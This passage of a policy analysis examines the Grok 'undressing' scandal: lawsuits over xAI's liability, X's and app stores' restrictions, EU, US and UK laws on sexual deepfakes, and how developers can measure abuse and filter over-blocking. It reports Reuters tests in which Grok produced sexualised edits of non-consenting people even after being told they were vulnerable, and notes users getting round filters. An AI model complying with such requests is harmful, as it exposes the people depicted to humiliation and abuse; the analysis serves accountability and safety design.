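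A court has begun to accept part of this reasoning in *Bouck*, a case about advertising. The judge allowed claims against a social media company to proceed on the theory that its generative AI tools could make it a creator of unlawful content, according to the law firm Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026). The firm cautions that the judge had to assume the plaintiffs' allegations were true, that other courts needn't follow the ruling, and that an appeals court may never confirm it.

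Plaintiffs can also get around Section 230 by suing over a product's design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the parents of young men who died in a high-speed crash sued the maker of Snapchat over a filter that showed how fast a user was moving. The appeals court held that the claim was about designing a dangerous product, not about publishing anyone's message, so Section 230 did not block it.

Downloadable models pose a different problem because the company that releases them doesn't make or publish the pictures users create. Lieff Cabraser (2026), a law firm representing children whose photographs users turned into abuse material, first sued xAI over Grok, including its licensing to other companies' apps. The firm later added Stability AI, which releases models that anyone can download and run. It alleges that Stability AI trained them on abuse material and released them without adequate safeguards,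 allowing others to build undressing apps on them. Stability AI's role is closer to Sony's in selling a video recorder, but the claims about its training data don't depend on what users chose to do.

### The suits over Grok

St. Clair sued xAI in a New York court on 15 January 2026, and the case moved to federal court almost immediately. The Verge reports that her lawyers call Grok "unreasonably dangerous as designed" and a public nuisance. They anticipated a Section 230 defence and argued that whatever Grok generates and publishes is "xAI's own creation". On the day the case moved, xAI sued her in Texas under its terms of service. A contract can determine which court hears a dispute, but it does little to settle who is responsible for the pictures, and it can't bind a woman who never signed up.

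A South Carolina woman using the name Jane Doe filed a class action in California on 23 January. *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that she posted a fully clothed photograph of herself on 2 January and found it altered the next day to show her in a bikini. The picture stayed up for three days, and more than a hundred people saw it. She says X refused to remove it. Her eleven claims include negligence, product liability, defamation and invasion of privacy, and her lawyers argue that the usual safeguards would have prevented the picture from being made. This argument depends on how easily xAI could have stopped the harm and doesn't require proof that the company wanted it.

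xAI has tried to move that fight as well. A judge refused to pause the case or transfer it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. On 30 July a judge let the women suing remain anonymous, having found their fear of threats and retaliation reasonable, as Kim (2026), in *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*, reports. Neither ruling decides whether xAI is responsible.

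The case that Lieff Cabraser brought for three Tennessee teenagers may force a decision about immunity, according to Amy Miller's *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (2026). Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* reports a more unusual allegation from another proposed class action, that xAI uses Grok's abusive pictures to train the model further. If a court found that to be true, xAI could hardly claim that only its users were responsible for the pictures.

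So far, Section 230 has come up mainly as a defence that plaintiffs expect. xAI's reported arguments rely more on its contracts and its users' conduct. When it sued the South Carolina man accused of making child abuse material, it cited a clause in its terms of service and asked the court to make him cover what his victims' lawsuits cost xAI. Techdirt finds it odd to sue a customer for using a tool in a way the company had made possible. The claim is reasonable if he did evade xAI's filters. But few users could cover such costs, and the clause doesn't establish that the user alone is responsible. A company asks to be reimbursed because it might have to pay.

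Virginia and Oregon took another route when they sued on 23 November, alleging that the companies misled consumers about Grok's safeguards. Virginia alleges that X announced changes in January to stop edits of real people in revealing clothes, while users could still make such pictures through Grok's separate app and website. Oregon goes further and calls it an unlawful trade practice to offer the tool at all with inadequate safeguards (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, says the company "knowingly designed" Grok without adequate safeguards (*Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok Accountable*). The San Francisco city attorney had already used a similar theory of unfair practices against the makers of an undressing app.

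A consumer-protection case over falsely promised safeguards largely avoids the question of whether users' choices relieve a company of responsibility, because the company itself made the promise. But such a case protects people as customers who relied on a promise, and a woman whose photograph a stranger uploaded may never have read one. Oregon's wider claim covers her situation better. X's safety team has replied that users deliberately got round the safeguards and that the company has since tightened them. The courts have not yet ruled on either state's case.

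In the London case, xAI's defence that users wrote their own prompts matters because British data protection law places responsibility on whoever decides why and how to use somebody's personal data. xAI also argues that the pictures of Asato it left online were so obviously artificial that they could not invade her privacy. That argument does not depend on whether a user asked for the pictures.

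## What platforms and legislatures have restricted, and in what form

Courts have barely begun to decide who is legally responsible for Grok's images, but companies and legislatures have already written rules about such images. Few of these rules mention women, even when the main aim was to protect women. The rules differ more in what they forbid, which determines which abusive images they miss and which harmless ones they block.

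### Five forms of restriction

A company or legislature can forbid sexualising a real person's picture, or allow it only with that person's consent. It can forbid a type of product, such as undressing apps, or forbid depicting real people at all. It can also protect one group and leave other rules to cover everyone else.

| Form | What it stops | What it costs | Does it name a group? |
|---|---|---|---|
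| Ban on an act | Sexualised edits of any real person | Edits that people want of themselves | Rarely |
| Consent rule | Edits the person has not authorised | Checks on identity and permission | No |
| Ban on a product type | Services built mainly for abuse | Little, if the definition is narrow | No |
| Ban on depicting real people | Nearly all abuse of a likeness, sexual or not | Satire, fan art, portraits, photo repair | No |
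| Protection for one group | Abuse of that group | Everyone else's protection | Yes |

Most rules combine several forms. Nearly all have stricter provisions for children, and hardly anyone objects that this singles out a group, because a child cannot consent to a sexual picture. Women can consent just as men can, and differ only in how often abusers target them, so a rule that protected only women would need a different justification.

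### X's measures of 9 and 14 January 2026

X's first measure, on the night of 8 to 9 January, limited Grok's image functions in public replies to paying subscribers but did not restrict what they could do with them. WIRED's *X Didn’t Fix Grok's ‘Undressing’ Problem* reports that far fewer undressed women appeared in Grok's public feed that Friday, but that Grok still made sexualised images for users with paid "verified" accounts.

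On 14 January X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people into "revealing clothing such as bikinis", whether or not the user paid. X also promised further restrictions in places where such pictures are illegal, but did not name them. The rule covered the act of editing and mentioned neither sex nor consent. It therefore ruled out jokes like Musk's bikini picture and the edits that some performers on the subscription site OnlyFans had requested of their own photographs. Dazed described those requests as an open embrace of the trend.

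The ban applied only to the account that answers in public threads, not to Grok's app, its website or the chat window inside X. Between 14 and 16 January, nine Reuters reporters, six men and three women, gave the chatbot fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. Reuters' *Elon Musk’s Grok still produces sexualised images at times* reports that Grok complied in 45 of 55 cases. In 31 of those 45, the reporters had told Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 that they would use the picture to degrade the person. After one reporter said that a shy male colleague had been abused as a child and did not consent, Grok drew him in a small grey bikini, covered in oil.

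The reporters tried again on 27 and 28 January, and Grok complied in 29 of 43 cases (67 per cent, down from 82). A gap of this size would appear by chance about one time in ten even if xAI had changed nothing. Reuters also sent the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all of them refused. The photographs showed both men and women, so these refusals suggest that a developer could readily build a safeguard covering both sexes.

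Before anyone published such a test, Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks on Grok, and Ofcom, the British media regulator, called X's changes "a welcome development". Fontana and colleagues measured an abuse rate of about 3 per cent in February and March, but their figure covers only public conversations on X, so it does not show what users could still make in the app.

### What an unequal safeguard shows

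A reporter for The Verge, a technology news site, uploaded photographs of himself and asked Grok to remove his clothes. According to Engadget, Grok did so for free in its app, in the chat window on X and on its website, which did not require an account. It put him in bikinis and fetish gear, and drew genitals he had not requested, visible through mesh underwear. Grok seemed to have become more careful with women, although ProPakistani's *Grok is Still Undressing People After Facing Bans, Just Not Women* (2026) says, despite its title, that this was true only "in some cases".

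Reuters' test suggests that women's protection was inconsistent. One reporter submitted a photograph of a woman, described her as a friend's sister who had not given permission, and got back a picture of a woman in a purple two-piece. Reuters did not give separate rates for men and women, and The Verge's result is based on one man, so nobody knows how large the difference was.

If the difference was real, xAI may have written or tuned its filters around complaints that came mostly from women. Or it may have used software that learned what a sexualised picture looks like from examples that mostly showed women, in which case nobody need have decided to treat the sexes differently. X's announced rule covered "real people", so any unequal effect would resemble the one in Griggs, except that here the disadvantage falls on men.

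Either way, step 1 of the neutrality argument no longer holds for the product as a whole. The model might redraw any body on request, but the product's filters did not treat every body alike. A defender of neutrality can correctly answer that the filters, added as a remedy, introduced the unequal treatment. A company that adds a filter therefore has to test it on men and women before calling the result neutral.

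An unequal safeguard can still prevent much harm. If 81 of 100 abusive edits show women and 19 show men, a filter that stops nine in ten of the edits of women and none of the edits of men would leave about 27 victims, 8 women and 19 men. A filter that stopped 73 per cent of all the edits would also leave about 27, roughly 22 women and 5 men. The two filters are equally good if only the number of victims matters, but someone who wants women's risk to fall to men's level may prefer the one that covers only women, although it makes a man's risk more than twice a woman's.

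The choice is artificial, because a developer can usually extend the check to men. The best excuse for not doing so is that men commonly go shirtless on beaches, so a filter should not treat a man's bare chest like a woman's. That explains why a filter would allow a shirtless picture of the reporter, but not why it would allow one of him in mesh underwear.

### Civitai and OpenAI

Civitai, which hosted many of the models that Hawkins and colleagues counted, chose the broadest restriction. In May 2025 it banned all models and images of real people, sexual or not. At the time it was under pressure from payment companies and from a new American law, the Take It Down Act.

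A blanket ban makes more sense for Civitai than it would for xAI. People run Civitai's models at home, where the site cannot see what they make, so a ban on the models themselves is much easier to check than a ban on sexual use, which is almost impossible to enforce. The blanket ban also hurts people who made harmless fan art or parodies. Since 96 per cent of the models of identifiable people in the earlier count depicted women, the ban mostly protects women without mentioning them. However, 404 Media, a technology news site, reported in July 2025 that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face.

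OpenAI, by contrast, loosened its rules on depicting public figures. Its early image generators blocked requests that named them. When it released a new generator inside ChatGPT in March 2025, it began to allow pictures of adult public figures unless they opted out, but kept its blocks on sexual images of real people. In Sora 2, a video app it launched that September, living people could appear in other users' videos only after recording themselves and granting permission, which they could later withdraw. OpenAI did not apply this rule to historical figures, but in October it stopped users from depicting Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained.

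An opt-out works for a politician whose staff can monitor how her image is used, but it does little for a musician who would first have to learn that the tool exists. Requiring permission in advance protects both, but it also lets the politician block satire. OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT avoid some of this conflict by treating who is depicted separately from what the image shows, so a user can mock a president but can't make a fake nude of one.

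### Undressing apps in Apple's and Google's stores

Apple and Google both ban undressing apps from their stores. Google's policy rules out apps that let users "nudify images of people", whether or not the people agree, while Apple prohibits apps that generate "nonconsensual intimate imagery". Apple added this wording in October 2026, three days after the Tech Transparency Project, an American group that investigates technology companies, asked it for comment on a report.

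For *Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify Apps* (2026), Tech Transparency Project researchers created four accounts for an invented 13-year-old boy, two in each company's app store, and turned on parental controls for one account in each store. They searched for 14 terms and tested the first 15 apps returned for each. Both stores blocked words such as "nudify" and "undress", but not "AI photo editor" or "face swap". The accounts could download 135 apps that undressed women in photographs or put them into sexual pictures and videos. Parental controls made no real difference, because both stores set age ratings from the developers' own descriptions. Some apps kept working on the test phones after Apple and Google removed them from their stores.

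The 135 apps had 5.5 billion downloads and had earned $3.9 billion. These totals cover all uses, so they are a poor guide to how often people use the apps for abuse. They suggest that many of the apps are popular general-purpose photo and video editors with weak filters, not undressing apps. A store reviewer who looks only for apps that advertise undressing will miss them. Apple has also tightened its rule against hidden features, because some developers add an undressing function after the review.

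The researchers tested the apps only with computer-generated pictures of women, so their report doesn't show whether the same apps undress men, but it is good evidence that the stores failed to enforce their rules. WIRED pointed out that Apple and Google also kept Grok and X in their stores in January, while Grok was undressing women in public.

### The European ban on undressing systems

The European Union has banned certain AI systems instead of relying on store reviewers. The ban amends the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and has applied since 2 December 2026. The European Commission's original proposal of November 2025 did not include it. The member states' governments and the European Parliament each added a version in spring 2026, after the Grok scandal, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

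The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) covers realistic material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. A company may not put a system on the market if it is intended to produce such material, or if its design makes such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the company has no adequate safeguards. The second condition covers general-purpose editors. Users break the law only if they use a system to produce such material.

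Under this rule, the company must answer for foreseeable misuse, whatever penalty the user also faces, which contradicts the claim in step 3 that any wrong belongs to the users. Companies may still develop systems that could make such pictures, provided that they control what reaches the public. Suitable measures include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. A system intended for intimate pictures also needs a reliable way to collect and prove consent.

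The prohibition protects any "identifiable natural person", but the explanatory part of the regulation describes this material as sexual violence "in particular" against women. The regulation's list of intimate parts includes exposed female breasts and nipples but not male ones, so an editing tool that removes a shirt may break the law if the person is a woman but not if he is a man. Grok's Spicy videos showed topless women and shirtless men, and by that standard only the women were exposed.

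The same list leaves a large gap, because the ban does not cover partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts. The regulation also mentions try-on apps as a legitimate use. The edited picture Yukari found of herself in a plain bikini would probably fall outside the ban, though data protection or criminal law might still apply. A transparent bikini or one that bares the buttocks could be covered. If legislators closed the gap, they would need another way to protect shops that let customers try on swimwear virtually.

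In the first days of the EU's ban on AI nudifiers, enforcement had hardly started. Benjamin Shultz and the journalist Alexios Mantzarlis could still open nine of the ten most popular undressing sites from at least two EU countries (Mantzarlis with Shultz, 2026, *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*). They uploaded a computer-generated picture of a woman to all ten. Eight removed clothing, and six undressed her completely for free. The only safeguard was a box that users ticked to confirm they had consent, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026). This protects almost nobody, because the person pictured never sees the box.

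The nudification sites had more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). On the first day of the ban, only one site, which operated under Estonian law, appeared to be gone. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, and the Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such tools from spreading. A first-day check is little evidence of how well the ban will work after a year, but sites run from outside Europe have little reason to fear a fine.

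The Commission also has an older case against X, an investigation announced on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The case was still undecided in early December. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as "low risk". Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new ban as much as it needed to enforce existing law.

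### American and British law

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, is the main US federal law on nonconsensual intimate images. The act makes it a crime to publish an intimate image of an identifiable adult without consent, whether the image is real or a "digital forgery", punishable by up to two years in prison. For a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must show that a reasonable person could not distinguish the image from a real one, that it is not a matter of public concern, and that the publisher intended or caused harm. The rules for images of children are stricter. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

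The Act punishes people for publishing or threatening to publish a fake nude, but not for making one and keeping it. Like the EU ban, it protects an "identifiable individual" of either sex but includes only the female nipple in its definition of intimate images. It also would not cover an ordinary edit that puts someone in a bikini. Thirty-five state attorneys general went further and asked xAI how it would prevent non-consensual images of people in bikinis, underwear or suggestive poses. California's attorney general ordered the company on 16 January to stop generating non-consensual explicit images.

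State laws add to the federal one. By 2023, 48 states had laws on intimate images shared without consent, though many covered only real photographs. California's AB 621, in force since January 2026, lets victims sue people who knowingly help others make or share sexual deepfakes. The defendants can include a company that keeps providing services to a deepfake site after receiving evidence of what the site does.

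British law comes closer to punishing the request. Since January 2024 it has been a crime in England and Wales to share a real or fake intimate image without consent. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also made it an offence to create such a fake of an adult or to ask for one, and the government brought both offences into force in February 2026, after the Grok scandal. A user can commit the offence of asking even if the software refuses. The British definition of an intimate image includes breasts or buttocks covered only by underwear, so it covers pictures that the American and EU rules leave out. A court would still have to decide how far it applies to swimwear.

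None of these offences depends on the victim's sex. The same is true of the offence of sharing manipulated sexual images in the EU's 2024 directive on violence against women, which member states must put into national law by June 2027. Legislators can thus give the abuse of women as their reason for a rule that also protects men.

Shultz and colleagues note that Britain, like the United States, now requires removal of the pictures within 48 hours, while the EU sets no fixed deadline. They object that European rules rely on victims to find the pictures themselves, and that the strictest duties apply to the largest platforms although most of the pictures are on small sites, often abroad.

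### Whether the new rules reduced the abuse

The most direct evidence on deterrence comes from Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*. The House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April 2025, and a week later MrDeepfakes, the best-known site for sexual deepfakes, closed after losing an important service provider. The researchers studied what happened next on 4chan and on two large pornographic forums, which they call Website A and Website B to avoid advertising them.

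To estimate what would have happened without these events, they compared each section devoted to fakes with a weighted average of other sections of the same site that had followed it closely before 28 April. They treated any later gap as the effect. To check that the gap was unusual, they repeated the calculation for sections with other kinds of pornography, which the events should not have affected.

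| Section | Change per week, compared with the estimate |
|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 posts |
| Website A, fakes | +737 posts, +111 newly active contributors |
| Website B, AI-generated | +103 posts, +11 newly active contributors |
| Website B, fakes | +17 posts (not significant) |
| Website B, celebrities | −65 posts (not significant) |

Of 1,000 sampled opening posts on the 4chan board, 86 per cent were requests for sexual fakes, mostly of private people such as girlfriends, co-workers and classmates. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the closure moved activity to other sites without reducing it. They compare this with 2018, when Congress passed laws against online sex trafficking and two large advertising sites closed, after which advertisements and visits to foreign sites increased. MrDeepfakes had opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfakes forum.

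The study is better evidence that these events did not cut activity on the three sites than that they increased it. AI image tools improved quickly during those months, which would increase posts in a section for AI fakes but not in one for ordinary pornography. Website A began to diverge in March, before the House voted. 4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April, just before the period in question, and there were too few comparison boards for the 4chan result to reach the usual level of statistical significance. Some of the new posts must have come from former MrDeepfakes users, so the total across all sites may have grown less than the figures suggest, or even fallen.

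The data also end in September 2025, eight months before platforms had to remove pictures within 48 hours. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro therefore measured how people reacted to a new law and a closed website, not to prosecutions or fines. They found no sign that anyone was taking pictures down from the sites they studied.

Forum users keep track of the law, though not always accurately. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) quotes a 4chan user who told others in August 2025 that sexual fakes of celebrities were still legal in Britain. Making them was not yet an offence, but sharing them had been one for a year and a half. The paper concludes that a single measure will probably not be enough, and recommends stricter rules for the payment companies, model hosts and file-sharing services that the forums depend on.

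### "Content-neutral" in American free-speech law

In "content-neutral capability", "content-neutral" describes a tool, but in American free-speech law it describes a rule. A rule is content-neutral if it applies regardless of what someone says or shows, as a limit on the volume of concerts in a park does. Courts uphold such a rule fairly readily if it serves an important purpose and leaves people other ways to speak.

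A rule is content-based if officials have to look at the message to know whether the rule applies. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a town's rules for outdoor signs because they treated signs pointing to a church service more harshly than political ones. A content-based rule usually has to pass strict scrutiny, which means the government must prove that the rule serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary.

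A ban on sexualised pictures of real people is content-based in this sense, because applying it requires looking at the picture. A law against all image editors would be content-neutral but far more restrictive. Calling a rule or a tool neutral therefore does not show that the rule is less restrictive or the tool safer.

Some state supreme courts have upheld laws against sharing real intimate photographs without consent. In *People v. Austin* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court held that the state's law was content-neutral because guilt depended on consent, not on what the picture showed. The supreme courts of Vermont and Minnesota treated similar laws as content-based but upheld them because protecting sexual privacy was a compelling interest. A fake reveals nothing private about the woman's body, so the government has to rely on other harms, such as humiliation and the theft of her likeness.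 That argument is stronger for a realistic nude than for a bikini picture or a cartoon, which helps to explain why the Take It Down Act covers a fake only if it looks real and shows intimate parts.

An American law that protected only women would be far more vulnerable to constitutional challenge than a gender-neutral one. In 1984, following a proposal by the feminists Catharine MacKinnon and Andrea Dworkin, Indianapolis adopted an ordinance against pornography, which it defined as the "graphic sexually explicit subordination of women". A federal appeals court struck it down in *American Booksellers v. Hudnut* (1985). The judges accepted that such pictures tend to perpetuate the subordination of women, but held that the city could not ban one view of women and allow another. In *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance against symbols that provoked anger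 over race, religion or gender, partly because it singled out those subjects. These rulings give American legislators a constitutional reason to write "an identifiable individual" even when they mean to protect women.

### The case against broad bans

Civil-liberties groups mostly accept that publishing a realistic fake nude of someone can be a crime. They object to the Take It Down Act's rule that platforms must remove reported pictures within 48 hours. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for free speech and privacy online, argued that this rule covers more kinds of pictures than the Act's criminal part and has too few safeguards against false reports. A platform that keeps a reported picture risks a penalty from the Federal Trade Commission, but is protected if it removes a lawful picture in good faith. A cautious company with thousands of reports to handle will therefore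 remove whatever people report.

Powerful people can exploit the removal rule. Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the bill himself, saying nobody was treated worse online. Even the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which helps victims of image abuse and is led by Mary Anne Franks, supported the criminal part of the bill but not the removal rule. Supporters answer that speed is essential because copies spread quickly, and that the picture of the South Carolina woman suing xAI stayed up for three days. Both sides could accept a fast rule with penalties for false reports, which would protect victims without rewarding people who abuse the rule.

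Bans on depicting real people threaten more speech. In February 2025 somebody used screens in a government building to play a computer-generated video of Trump kissing Musk's feet. The Take It Down Act does not cover such satire, but a rule like Civitai's would prohibit it. A private website can make that choice, since users can go elsewhere. A legislature that did the same would outlaw a long-standing form of political mockery. *It Takes a Forum*, which favours stricter regulation, also warns against laws that do unintended damage, citing online age checks, whose effects have gone well beyond protecting children.

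### Filters that block pictures of women

Women are often the most likely to have harmless pictures blocked by a nudity filter. Researchers call the refusal of legitimate requests over-blocking, and distinguish it from failing to catch abuse. A filter that has learned to associate women's bodies with sex will over-block women more than men.

In 2023, journalists working for the Guardian tested image-moderation software from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. It tended to rate photographs of women, including pictures of exercise and medical examinations, as more sexually suggestive than comparable photographs of men. One of the journalists, Gianluca Mauro, photographed himself shirtless in long trousers, and Microsoft's software scored the picture 22 per cent for "raciness". When he put on a bra, which covered more of him, the score rose to 97 per cent. The tests used a small number of chosen pictures,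 so they do not give an error rate, but that rise is hard to explain unless the software was reacting to signs that the person was a woman.

OpenAI measured a similar effect on a much larger scale. When it filtered sexual and violent pictures out of the training data for DALL-E 2 in 2022, the word "woman" became 14 per cent less frequent in the captions and the word "man" only 6 per cent. The model trained on the filtered data produced fewer women, so OpenAI gave the remaining pictures different weights in training to correct this. Some of the difference arose because more of the sexual pictures on the web show women, so even an accurate filter would have removed more pictures of women. OpenAI thought that bias in the filter itself might also have contributed.

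In 2020 Instagram's software removed a Brazilian user's post about breast cancer because it showed nipples. The Oversight Board, an independent panel that reviews Meta's decisions, ruled that the post should have stayed up. It added that using inaccurate software to enforce different rules for male and female nipples restricts women's freedom of expression more than men's.

A filter can wrongly refuse many harmless edits even when abuse is common. Suppose that users request 100,000 edits, half of women and half of men, and that 3,000 are abusive. If 80 per cent of the abusive edits are of women, there are 47,600 harmless edits of women and 49,400 of men. A filter that wrongly refuses 8 per cent of the harmless edits of women and 2 per cent of those of men would block about 1,000 harmless edits of men and 3,800 of women, more than the 2,400 abusive edits of women it was meant to stop. Some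 of these refusals may not affect the woman pictured, since somebody else may have made the request, but many will affect women editing photographs of themselves.

These errors do not justify allowing abusive edits. Being refused an edit to a holiday photograph is annoying, but a published fake nude can drive someone out of school. Developers can reduce the errors by checking what an edit changes instead of how much skin the result shows. The EU regulation partly does this by exempting edits that do not increase the exposure of intimate parts. Under such a test, a woman in a swimsuit could change the sky behind her, but a user who tried to replace a stranger's coat with a swimsuit would be refused.

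## How a developer can assess a capability whose abuse is concentrated

Checking what an edit changes is only one way to make an image editor safer. To choose between designs, a developer needs some idea of how much abuse each would stop and what it would cost other users. The three-step test that grew out of Griggs supplies the first three steps of a review, and the fourth is there because users change their behaviour once a tool is out:

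1. Estimate the abuse, by group and by severity.
2. Ask which legitimate uses need the capability, and which part of it they need.
3. Look for a design that keeps those uses and does less harm.
4. Measure again after release.

### What a developer can find out before launch

Step 1 can begin with the matched test missing from the evidence on Grok, using photographs of men and women in similar clothes, poses and settings. If the editor complied with 20 per cent of the requests about women and 10 per cent of those about men, about 200 photographs of each sex would usually be enough to detect the difference. Testers can avoid creating victims by using photographs of themselves, as Reuters' reporters did, or images of computer-generated people.

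Ofcom calls this kind of exercise an abusability evaluation, by analogy with usability. In its February 2025 draft guidance on the safety of women and girls, it suggests that some testers play the abuser and that companies repeat the exercise even when the product has not changed, because abusers adapt. It also warns that security teams tend to picture an attacker as a stranger and forget about partners. For an image editor, that means testing with the holiday photographs a former boyfriend would have on his phone as well as press pictures of actresses.

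These tests cannot show whom users will pick, because the testers choose the photographs. The developer has to forecast that from similar tools. By the time xAI put its edit button on X in December 2025, Hawkins and colleagues had found that women were 96 per cent of the identifiable people in downloadable deepfake models, so any developer could have forecast that women would suffer most. The amount of abuse is much harder to forecast, since estimates of the sexualised share of Grok's images range from 3 to 65 per cent, depending on the month and the definition.

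The developer also needs a scale of severity, because a count that treats a joke about a president the same as a fake nude of a schoolgirl is of little use. The scale should account for how much the picture exposes, who can see it, and whether the same person has been targeted before. Organisations that support victims can help write it, and Ofcom suggests in its draft that they be paid, since many are short of money. Even careful raters will disagree. In Fontana and colleagues' study, three of the researchers separately judged the same 200 conversations, and their agreement on whether a user had asked for an abusive picture was 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They sometimes differed over whether an image was intimate at all. Several people should therefore rate the same sample, and the developer should report how often they disagreed.

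For step 2, the developer learns more by asking who needs each part of the capability than by asking whether anyone has a good reason to edit photographs of real people, since many do. Online shoppers want an editor that changes clothes, but mostly in photographs of themselves. Someone restoring a family portrait needs it to work on other people, including dead people who cannot consent, but doesn't need it to show more of their bodies. A satirist needs it to work on politicians, but usually doesn't need to undress them. Hardly anyone needs the edited picture to appear under a stranger's post. Interviews and trials before launch can show which uses people want, but trial users who know the company is watching are unlikely to reveal how they would abuse the tool.

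Ofcom's draft has a good example of the narrow change to look for in step 3. Some services let users make and share lists of other users, and abusers have used these lists to pick targets for mass harassment. A service could tell people when somebody adds them to a list, or ask their permission first, and the lists would remain useful for other purposes. X could likewise have asked whoever posted a photograph for permission before letting strangers edit it, or sent the result only to the person who requested it.

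Blocking certain words is the easiest design. More than half of the requests that CIR collected in January repeated similar phrases with no purpose beyond undressing or degrading someone, and CIR thinks a platform could block these without much effect on other users. CIR's keyword search probably exaggerates the repetition. A word list also misses a common method that Fontana and colleagues describe, in which the user gives Grok a picture of the target and a picture of a costume and asks it to combine them. Users also find ways around restrictions. On 9 January, CIR's analysts took 15 minutes to find two methods that people were using to make child abuse material with Grok.

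Suspending abusive accounts could prevent much of the abuse. In Fontana and colleagues' sample, 170 repeat requesters were responsible for 857 of the 1,526 confirmed cases. If X had suspended each of them after their first case, it would have prevented 687 cases, or 45 per cent of the total. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that X catches every first offence immediately and that nobody opens a new account. Six of the 20 most prolific accounts in CIR's sample had joined only in 2025.

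The table lists what a developer should have for each step before launch and what it will learn only when people use the tool.

| Step | Evidence before launch | What only use can show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Abuse | Matched tests, victim shares from similar tools, a severity scale | How much abuse there is, and whether the same people are targets repeatedly |
| 2. Legitimate uses | Interviews and trials for each part of the capability | How often people use each part |
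| 3. Design | Abuse stopped and harmless edits refused, with the same test pictures for every design | Ways round the safeguard |
| 4. Remeasurement | A plan for sampling, and a level of abuse at which the company will switch the feature off | Whether the safeguard protects everyone it should |

The plan should state the level of abuse at which the company will switch the feature off, because it will find it hard to choose that level fairly once the feature is popular.

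### A hypothetical editor with ten million edits a month

This hypothetical example uses rates similar to those that Fontana and colleagues measured on X. Users of a general-purpose editor make 10 million edits of real people a month. Three per cent are abusive, of which 243,000 show women and 57,000 show men. Half of the legitimate edits show women. The developer has a filter that stops 90 per cent of the abusive edits it checks and wrongly refuses 2 per cent of the legitimate ones. (The model that Fontana and colleagues used to find suspicious conversations wrongly flagged about 2.3 per cent of the others.)

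The developer could apply the filter to everyone or only to women. It could also weaken the women's filter until the numbers for women and men are equal, or stop all editing of real people.

| Policy | Abusive edits of women | Abusive edits of men | Total | Women per man | Legitimate edits refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 243,000 | 57,000 | 300,000 | 4.3 | 0 |
| Filter for everyone | 24,300 | 5,700 | 30,000 | 4.3 | 194,000 |
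| Filter for women only | 24,300 | 57,000 | 81,300 | 0.4 | 97,000 |
| Weaker filter for women only | 57,000 | 57,000 | 114,000 | 1.0 | 97,000 |
| No editing of real people | 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 9,700,000 |

The second policy, a filter for everyone, removes nine-tenths of the abuse but leaves the ratio of women to men among the targets unchanged, because it cuts both numbers in the same proportion. The fourth policy brings the ratio to 1 but leaves nearly four times as much abuse as the second, and the additional victims are a result of the developer's choice of a worse filter. Applying the full-strength filter only to women reverses the imbalance, and men become 70 per cent of the targets. A developer who had promised to bring the ratio down to 1 would have to choose the fourth policy over the second, although the second is better for both women and men.

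A supporter of the women-only filter can make a better argument from the last column. Covering women refuses 97,000 legitimate edits and stops 218,700 abusive ones, or 0.4 wrongful refusals for each abusive edit stopped. Extending the filter to men refuses another 97,000 legitimate edits but stops only 51,300 abusive ones, or 1.9 wrongful refusals for each. The extension is therefore worth making only if an abusive edit is at least about twice as bad as a wrongly refused one. It surely is, since someone whose edit is refused can try again or use other software.

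The developer also cannot settle the matter before launch, because the answer depends on how much abuse occurs. If only 0.1 per cent of the edits were abusive, the same filter would stop 9,000 of them and refuse about 200,000 legitimate edits, or about 22 for each abusive edit stopped. Many companies would then look for a more precise filter, or would check only edits that expose more of the body.

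The 300,000 are edits, not people. If abusers returned to the same women more often than to the same men, the ratio of women to men among victims would be lower than 4.3.

### What the ratio is good for

A developer who ignored the ratio would miss some faults. Suppose that before a filter was added, there were 4.3 cases of abuse against women for every case against men, and that afterwards there were 0.4, while the number of cases against men stayed the same. The total would have fallen by almost three-quarters and looked like a success, but the ratio would reveal that the filter worked for women and failed for men, which is what The Verge's reporter seems to have found with Grok. A ratio can also rise. A filter trained mostly on celebrities, for example, might hardly reduce abuse of private women, and only a breakdown by type of target would reveal it.

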